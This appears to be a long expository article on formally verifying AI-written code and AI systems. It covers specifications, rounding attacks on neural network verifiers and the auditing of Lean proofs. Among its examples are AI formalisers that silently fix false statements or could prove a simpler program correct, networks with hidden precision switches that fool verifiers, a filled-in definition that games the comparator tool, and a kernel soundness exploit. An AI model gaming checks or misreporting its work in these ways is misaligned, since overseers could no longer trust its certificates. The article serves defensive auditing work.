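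A proof about a harness may not even rule out crashes in the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. Its reading function should never go past the end of the data, but it mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the data instead of the remaining length.

Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first request returns bytes 1 to 40. The function compares the second request with the total length, not the remaining length, so it copies bytes 41 to 80, and the last 16 are beyond the end of the data. But the harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The total and remaining lengths are equal on a single read, so the harness never crashes on any input, and a proof of that is correct.

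Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of calls, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". A proof for every input then covers every legal way of using the library. The harness has to exclude illegal sequences, such as reading before opening, because a crash there is the caller's fault. AI agents work out the rules from the library's code and documentation. Lim and colleagues checked the results by hand and published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers.

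Such proofs would be much more valuable than the existing ones, but they are harder because the prover must handle long sequences of calls that affect one another. They also involve an AI system in writing the specification, which Anthropic and Theorem had avoided. If an agent wrongly concluded that programs may read only once, the proof would miss the same bug. The example uses an invented library, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 real libraries have such bugs.

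### Specifying secrecy for Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of properties specific to one program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that AI agents verified parts of libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Google DeepMind worked with machine code, here for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones.

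They proved four main properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that outsiders don't learn the key that two phones agree on when they first connect.
- Authentication means that each phone is communicating with the one it is supposed to.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secure again after a theft, once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

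A program that never sent a message would have all four properties, so users also need evidence that messages arrive, but ordinary tests and daily use provide plenty of that.

An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove, people had to review only about 1% of the code, and the process took four weeks.

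Reports differ on the length of the proofs. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 6.5 million. The paper's figure is more precise, and the two don't strictly contradict each other. The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model on which the proofs rest matter more for judging the certificate. They would fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page, and an error in them could make the proofs worthless.

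Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume the cryptography is perfect. In a symbolic proof, an attacker can intercept, copy and replace messages but can never decrypt one without the key. Symbolic proofs are good for finding mistakes in how a protocol combines its parts. But a symbolic proof would remain valid even if someone broke the encryption itself and could read the messages.

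Chaudhuri and colleagues also give computational proofs, which drop this assumption. Such proofs usually treat the attacker as a program with limited time, and show that it has a negligible chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The computational proofs therefore still depend on an unproved assumption, though a much weaker one than the symbolic proofs need.

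The proofs also cover only a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The Signal app adds much more that the proofs don't cover. If a phone shows messages on its locked screen, for example, anyone who picks it up can read them without breaking any of the four properties.

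As a test, DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is useful evidence about the specification because at least two real mistakes violate it. The evidence would be stronger with more bugs, and with bugs that nobody involved knew about beforehand.

### A proof for ordinary PC processors

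A project by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 deals with x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Its instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's, and glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, is much more complicated than the C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. Leip gives the example of a routine that compares two pieces of text. It has 14 instructions on RISC-V with the simpler library, while the version that glibc selected on Zellic's test machine has 316.

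Zellic began work in mid-September 2026 and published a research preview on October 30. The preview contains a Lean model of x86 programs and proofs about a few of them. One proof covers every run of a program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The specification requires every run that reaches the author's own code to end in a particular way.

This specification allows a run to crash while glibc is starting up, although it limits what such a run can write. If the program always crashed at that stage, the main guarantee would be true but useless. The proof leaves this possibility open, but a simple test can rule it out, since one successful run of the real program is enough.

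Zellic's proof also assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in its test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs allow for every response their model of Linux can give, and they cover 123 libraries, while Zellic's preview covers a few programs. Zellic's achievement is a proof for the kind of processor and C library that people actually use, although its programs, too, are single-threaded and include their own copy of the C library.

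### Ways to test a specification

DeepMind's test with old bugs is an example of mutation testing, in which someone deliberately damages a working program and checks whether the damaged versions still satisfy the specification. If one does, the specification is too weak. If the original program doesn't satisfy it, either the specification is too strong or the program was already wrong.

Here are the three specifications for sorting, tested on five programs.

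| Program | In order | In order, same length | In order, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| Replaces every number with 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| Sorts but removes duplicates | passes | fails | fails |
| Returns its input unchanged | fails | fails | fails |
| Tries every possible order | passes | passes | passes |

To show that a program fails, you need an input on which it gives a forbidden output. The last row also shows the main limit of the method. None of the three specifications restricts running time, but we can see this only because someone thought to include a very slow program.

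A specification can also be empty, for example when its conditions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a formalising model a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model's Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds and Lean can prove the false step. AutoIP's routine test would catch this because it requires an example that meets the conditions. For software, the example would be an input the specification allows, together with a run that reaches the part of the program in question.

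Another method is to try to prove something that the specification should imply. For example, sorting a list and sorting its reverse should give the same result. This follows from the version with counts, because only one list is in order and has the right counts, but not from the version with lengths. A program that returns all zeros if the first number is 1, and all ones otherwise, would turn 1, 2 into 0, 0 and 2, 1 into 1, 1. Both results are in order and have the right length.

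If the specification describes a model of the program instead of the program, someone also has to check that the model matches the program. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. This can't prove that they are equivalent, but it catches some errors with little effort.

People still have to decide what the software is for. Tolmach and Klaus take the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it works, someone must choose whether "works" means that items come out in the order they went in, that no part of the program ever has to wait forever, or only that the queue never corrupts memory. Someone must also decide whether to assume the computer can run out of memory. Reviewers can check these choices if the specification states them, but they can easily miss a choice nobody noticed making.

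### How often AI systems write bad specifications

Tolmach and Klaus cite recent results from SysMoBench, in which researchers asked AI models to describe existing systems in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. The best-known models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

In one case, Claude was asked to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, implements Raft, a published method for keeping such copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, the real program replaced old votes with new ones, while the model's description kept both. A proof about either description could be valid without applying to the program it was meant to describe.

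Another study looked at specifications that AI models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. Some left out assumptions about the input, some allowed wrong outputs and some ruled out correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

The study with the false step about 3^x found that all the specialised formalising models it tested sometimes corrected a false statement without flagging the change. The models that were best at formalising true statements did this most, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by that measure. A developer who wants to find a mistake in a program needs the formal version to contain the mistake too.

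These figures come from different tasks and can't be combined into one error rate. Tolmach and Klaus also work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how hard specifications are. But they don't dismiss AI-written ones. They report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. A poor specification is much less dangerous when the goal is to find bugs, because a developer can detect a false alarm by running the program, whereas a false assurance gives nobody a reason to check.

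### What a narrow guarantee is worth

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) centers on the difference between bug reports and formal proofs. A bug report is a claim about one case, which a person can check, whereas a formal proof is a claim about every case, so a mistake in any definition can undo it, and definitions are hard to check. Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall, but wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

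Keles also argues that some parts of software have no general notion of correctness. A database is like a car's engine, with a precise job that engineers can describe. A user interface is more like the seat: designers have guidelines and users have preferences, but there is no formula for getting it right. Engineers can prove that a button is always on the screen, but not that people will understand what it does.

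Reputation used to make up for some of these problems. When specialists announced a verified program, the years of work and peer review behind it gave others some reason to think the property was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine.

Other critics say more bluntly that formal code can be as sloppy as any other AI output. A model may get definitions wrong, as in Meta's textbook project, or it may replace an overly complicated program with a simpler one and prove that correct instead. If asked to check a faulty sorting program, it might fix the program first and then report that it was correct.

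The best reply is that a narrow property can still rule out a whole class of attacks. An attacker can exploit a buffer overflow in libexpat regardless of what the surrounding program is for or whether its menus make sense. "Never uses memory it shouldn't" means the same thing for a database and a drawing program, which is why software could generate the specifications for 123 libraries automatically. Keles's argument about user interfaces doesn't apply to such properties.

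The complaint about sloppy formalisation is also weaker here. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, no AI system chose the property or wrote a simplified model of the library, because the proof is about the compiled program itself. The complaint applies much better to cases such as Etcd, where an AI model writes a new description of a program and the proof is about that description.

But the reply applies only to what the proof covers. In the made-up library, reading twice causes the kind of memory error that the proof was supposed to exclude, and an attacker could exploit it in any program that reads data in pieces. "Verified" is therefore too short a label even for a property this simple. A more accurate label would be "this harness, compiled for RISC-V, never crashes on inputs under 64 MB". Developers who read it would also know that they still have to check the other ways their own programs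 call the library.

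## Accounting for numerical approximation

Even with the right specification, a proof may not apply to the running system because computers round numbers. Proofs about AI systems usually treat numbers as exact, including real numbers that no program can calculate exactly, but computers store only a limited number of digits, so the running system can behave differently from the one in the proof. Bounds that allow for every error may be correct but too loose to be useful. If nobody can check every case, a certificate may instead rest on random samples, which are occasionally misleading.

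### Why rounding can break a proof

In real arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1, but in double precision, the standard 64-bit format, it is 0. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits of a number, so it cannot represent odd numbers above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). The computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, a neighbouring even number. The result also depends on the order of operations, since (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

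Rounding can make a program violate even simple theorems about the function it computes. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that a 32-bit version sometimes decreases.

Most research on this problem concerns neural networks that classify images. A local robustness certificate for such a network proves that no change to a particular image, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers which neglect rounding can issue false certificates. They searched for images where the smallest change that alters the answer is almost exactly the certified size, so a tiny rounding error can change the result. They also built networks whose weights made a less precise kind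 of verifier give wrong results.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this isn't enough, because these verifiers bound the exact answer while the deployed network computes a rounded one. They demonstrated this by hiding switches in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The network containing it was right 98.11% of the time on a 64-bit system and 0.11% of the time on a 32-bit one.

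Other switches respond to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes together. Adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. Starting with 2²⁴ gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it. On one graphics processor, a network with an easier switch of this type had 0.11% accuracy when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten.

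Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers in ten set-ups, and none detected the precision switch or the hardest of the three order switches. The precision switch is the stronger evidence, because the hardest order switch did not activate in any of the eight environments they tested.

### Certificates for networks as people run them

These attacks require tampering with the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested ordinary networks, using a certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). The certifier's developers had proved its code correct but acknowledged some remaining floating-point issues.

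The certifier compares the score of the network's chosen answer with the score of each alternative, and bounds how quickly the gap can change as the image changes. If the gap is 5 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, moving the image by 0.3 reduces the gap by at most 3, so the answer stays the same. Such bounds usually overestimate how quickly the gap can change, and Murray wanted to know whether the overestimate was large enough to cover rounding errors.

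Murray found false certificates on ordinary networks, but only for tiny changes, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search found none at 0.3, the usual size of change for the digit network.

Rounding is a minor risk only if the supplier of the network is honest. Murray also considered an attacker who controls the weights, adds 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer, and adjusts the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier's bounds stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but a search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

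Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the gap between scores to cover that as well. For the digit network, this reduced the share of certified images only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many large AI models use, the method certified no images.

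Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to have to make strong assumptions about where a network runs. If the order of operations and the number format are fixed, a verifier can follow the same steps and bound the actual output. A certificate should therefore list the number format, hardware and software it covers, and a user who changes any of them needs a new certificate.

### Bounds that are correct but too loose

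Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. It can account for rounding by rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. But if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic calculates the range of x − x as 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. This range contains the true answer, which is always 0, but it is too wide because the method treats the two x's as if they could differ. Splitting the original interval into ten equal parts narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times as much computation.

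Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute max(x, 0), and the network outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic again gives −1 to 1.

Verifiers improve on this by *relaxing* the problem, which means replacing each neuron's bent graph with straight lines above and below it. Here, max(x, 0) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same argument at least −1/2. The range is half as wide because the verifier keeps x as a symbol and can cancel it.

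If that isn't enough, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x otherwise, so the difference is exactly 0 in each case, which completes the proof. With 50 such neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, so a good verifier uses branch and bound, splitting only the cases that the relaxation can't settle.

### What neural network verifiers can prove

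An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests what these methods can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second. Here are α,β-CROWN's results on five types of network.

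| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
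| Safety checks for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold over a whole range of states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same answer throughout a box of sentence encodings | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound, and the designers removed problems that a simple method could solve. The safety checks come closest to what most people would want, since they cover every state in the allowed range, not just those near one example, but the networks they check have at most six inputs.

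A proof about language may cover very little, as the sentence classifiers show. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes these numbers as input. The verified box encloses the encodings of known rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

A robustness certificate also doesn't mean the answer is right. In one of Murray's tests, on particle physics data, the certifier approved 76.76% of the answers, but only 59.13% were both certified and correct, so about 23% of the certificates were for wrong answers. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure the strength of an attack, by checking how much further an altered image can change and still keep its wrong label.

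Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have done as well. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The competition requires a tool that refutes a property to supply a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the network. It doesn't require a checkable proof from a tool that reports a property as proved. Such a tool supplies only its verdict, which isn't a certificate. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

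Rounding complicates even counterexamples. If a counterexample violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof of the same property keeps its points too. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so its proofs may also fail when the network runs with rounded arithmetic.

### How errors grow from step to step

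An AI system often passes its results through several steps, each with its own error. Suppose step i adds an error of at most eᵢ, and can multiply any error in its input by at most Lᵢ, its sensitivity. After n steps:

total error ≤ e₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + e₂L₃…Lₙ + … + eₙ

Each step's error is multiplied by the sensitivity of every later step. With five steps, errors of 0.01 and sensitivities of 2, the contributions are 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to an error bound of 0.31, about six times the 0.05 from adding the errors alone. With twenty steps, the bound is over 10,000. The actual error may be far smaller, because errors can cancel and few inputs cause the worst case at every step, but a certificate can't use a smaller bound without a proof.

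The order of the steps also matters. If steps A and B each add an error of 0.01 and have sensitivities of 10 and 1 respectively, running A and then B gives an error bound of 0.02, while running B and then A gives 0.11. *Guarded Realization Semantics* (2026) therefore combines such certificates using a type of multiplication in which order matters.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to systems built around language models. Each step's certificate gives a sensitivity, which limits how much the step can amplify a change in its input, and a margin, which is the largest input change for which the step's guarantee holds. If three steps each have a sensitivity of 2 and a margin of 0.1, a change to the original input can be four times as large when it reaches the third step, so the whole guarantee holds only for changes below 0.025. But the user's input is text,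 and a small edit may change a sentence's encoding a lot. Someone has to bound that change separately or restrict the guarantee to a specified set of inputs.

### Error budgets for code generation

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes certificates for AI systems that write code. The certificates address how much the system's behaviour can change if someone rewords a prompt or replaces a model. The system interprets the prompt as a contract (a description of the required program), generates code, checks it, and accepts or rejects it.

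Priami measures differences in probability, so the errors from each step add up. If two prompts lead to the same contract 95% of the time, later steps can treat them differently only in the other 5%, however sensitive those steps are. Five steps that each add a difference of 0.01 give at most 0.05, whereas the total would be 0.31 if each step also doubled the error it received. But this measures only how often the behaviour changes, so a 5% chance of a disastrous program counts the same as a 5% chance of a slightly slower one if the certificate treats both as changes.

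The certificate declares:

- which behaviours count as the same at each step
- the initial difference between the two versions
- an upper limit on the difference that each step can add
- the chance that the statistical estimates are wrong
- the evidence that the final check rejects bad programs

The sum of the initial difference and the limits for each step then bounds the change in the probability of any declared outcome.

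Priami's test case is a request to return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. Six programs ran on all 121 lists of up to four numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. Whoever writes the certificate has to decide whether to compare only the returned lists or also the state of the original, because a program that overwrites the original is equivalent to one that makes a copy only under the first comparison.

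One prompt had a 5% chance of leading to a contract for overwriting the list. The difference of 0.05 between contracts shrank to 0.0275 between programs and 0.005 between final verdicts, within the limits. But Priami assigned the probabilities by hand, so the test confirms that the calculation works without showing that any language model meets the conditions. The programs may also be wrong even when the total is small, since the original system and its replacement may make the same mistakes.

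With a real model, the limits would usually come from repeated runs. Under Priami's formula, it takes about 749,000 runs per prompt to measure the difference between two prompts to within 0.01, with 95% confidence and five classes of behaviour. The result covers only the prompts tested, but the theorem requires a limit for every pair of prompts that counts as equivalent.

### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

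Randomised smoothing uses samples to certify one answer at a time. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which gives the answer the original gives most often when random noise is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight limit on how far an image can change without affecting the smoothed answer. If the leading answer has probability p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the safe distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

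Suppose a few trial runs suggest that a picture shows a cat. The user then classifies 1,000 fresh noisy copies, and 900 are labeled "cat". The true probability of that label could be lower than 0.9, but a standard inequality gives 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.841. Since Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a safe distance of about 0.5.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the samples mislead the user. Across a million pictures, up to about 1,000 certificates could be false on average. If a false claim has a 0.1% chance of passing, a supplier who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a certificate for it. The checker therefore has to generate the noise itself, much as the checker in the sumcheck protocol has to choose its own challenges.

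Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a distance of 0.5. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, so an attacker could change one value by half its full range. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input equally could move each by only a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

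Randomized smoothing treats the original network as a black box, so it works on networks too large for branch and bound. However, each smoothed answer takes many runs of the network, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. A user who runs the original network instead to save time loses the guarantee, because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier.

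### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Samples can also estimate a model's average accuracy, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wanted a proof (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, but they looked for shorter proofs, using the explanation that the models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output.

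The explanation makes it possible to check fewer inputs. For example, if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four different numbers. A still shorter proof considers two numbers at a time and assumes the worst about the rest.

| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
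| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its proved accuracy is another 25 points lower. All three results hold for the same models, so a low proved accuracy may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak model. A better argument can raise the proved accuracy without a longer calculation. For example, leaving out one algebraic trick lowered the third proof's figure to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

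Small errors were again the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues could replace a product of several matrices with a simple approximation and lose little. When they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, large networks may have no proof of good performance that is both short and tight. One alternative they suggest is to use arguments about typical errors, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

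Later work supports the link between explanations and proofs, but on similarly simple tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn the multiplication rules of mathematical groups, and found that a better explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores a possible way to apply this approach to larger models using crosscoders, which describe a network's activity with features shared across its layers, but leaves constructing a formal compact proof to future work.

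## Auditing the checker and everything it relies on

Someone satisfied with a formal statement and its numbers still has to trust whatever accepted the proof. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. In Lean, this base includes more than the kernel, and in 2026 people found flaws in both the kernel and the software around it.

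### What one Lean proof relies on

From top to bottom, a proof of a mathematical theorem relies on five layers:

1. The logic and its axioms must be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction.
2. The kernel must apply the rules of that logic correctly.
3. The compiler must translate the kernel's source code correctly. The runtime, which manages memory and handles very large numbers while the kernel runs, must work too.
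4. The operating system must load the right files and stop other programs from interfering with the kernel.
5. The processor and memory must carry out the instructions.

Of everything the checker relies on, mathematicians understand the logic best. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how Benjamin Werner translated set theory into a logic like Lean's in 1997, and a version of that logic back into set theory. Work by Werner and Mario Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems also agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Set theorists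 have studied inaccessible cardinals since the 1930s without finding a contradiction.

The bottom layers are a small concern when checking a theorem, because anyone can repeat the check on a different computer, where an accidental error is unlikely to recur.

A proof about a program also relies on a model of the machine that will run it, and repeating the check can't reveal an error in the model. Coopersmith (2026), writing on a security mailing list, gave the example of Spectre and Meltdown. These attacks, published in 2018, exploit processors that run instructions early based on a guess. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can use them to work out secret data. Formal proofs gave no protection because the processors behaved differently from the models.

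Translation tools can be another layer to audit. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method in which software translates a program from Rust into Lean, and AI systems then prove things about the translation. If the translation is wrong, the proof can be valid but apply to a different program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this risk by working with compiled code.

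### The audit, step by step

Lean's manual recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An auditor can treat them this way because nobody knows what their code does, without believing that the AI system meant any harm.

1. Build the proof in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a program can use. Building a Lean project runs code that its author chose, and that code could delete files or alter the auditor's own copy of the theorem.
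2. List the axioms with the command `#print axioms`. It should report at most the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.
3. Look in that list for placeholders and for steps that trust compiled code. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which appears as `sorryAx`. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran a calculation as compiled code and the kernel took the result on trust.
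4. Replay the finished proof in a separate kernel. Lean can export a proof as plain data, which a checker such as nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, reads without running any of the supplier's code.
5. Compare the theorem with a trusted copy.

A tool called comparator combines these steps. The auditor writes a challenge file stating the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the supplier submits a solution file. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds and exports both files in a sandbox. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. This catches a solution that looks right on screen but changes the meaning of a symbol.

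Comparator offers less protection if the challenge leaves a definition for the supplier to fill in. Here is an example from its documentation, slightly shortened:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The auditor wants the supplier to replace the first `sorry` with True or False. A supplier can instead define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis, and then easily prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The result passes every automatic check, so someone has to read what the supplier filled in.

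The list of axioms can also change when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes a one-line theorem that used two of Lean's three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0. The list changed because Lean 4.36.0 finds a different proof of a fact the theorem needs. The change is harmless, but it shows why a certificate should record the versions of Lean and its libraries.

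After a successful audit, the auditor still has to trust the logic, the sandbox and comparator itself, and assume that no single flaw fools every kernel. The sandbox is a real concern because it has a known vulnerability, which a future version of Linux is due to fix. Comparator's documentation includes a workaround.

### What it took to check Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, has no placeholders, and passed checks by comparator and nanoda.

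Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the proof. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise the same theorem. According to Xena, he put the code in a sandbox, tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled.

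The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and uses only elementary arithmetic, so almost all the work in this audit was computing. For the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, an auditor would have to read thousands of lines just for the definitions. Buzzard had to borrow the machine from the company whose proof he was checking, which is not ideal for an independent audit, but others can rent a similar machine and repeat the check.

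Compiling is slower than the kernel's check because it reruns the tactics that construct each proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. He also warns that the current way of exporting proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines, about 77 times the size of the Fermat proof.

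### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

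The proof was wrong, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the error to how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways to build it. For example, a family tree could be defined as a person together with a list of family trees. This definition is nested because "family tree" appears inside "list of". The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of family trees".

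The false proof worked as follows.

1. Some types have a parameter that their contents never mention, like a label on a box that doesn't affect what is inside.
2. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, parameters of this kind disappeared.
3. The kernel therefore never checked whatever the author had put in that position.
4. The proof put an expression there that broke the rules of the logic, and used it to derive a contradiction.
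5. The negation of the Collatz conjecture follows from the contradiction, as does everything else.

Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, so the proof used a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura replied that an attacker has other ways around the front end, so the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself.

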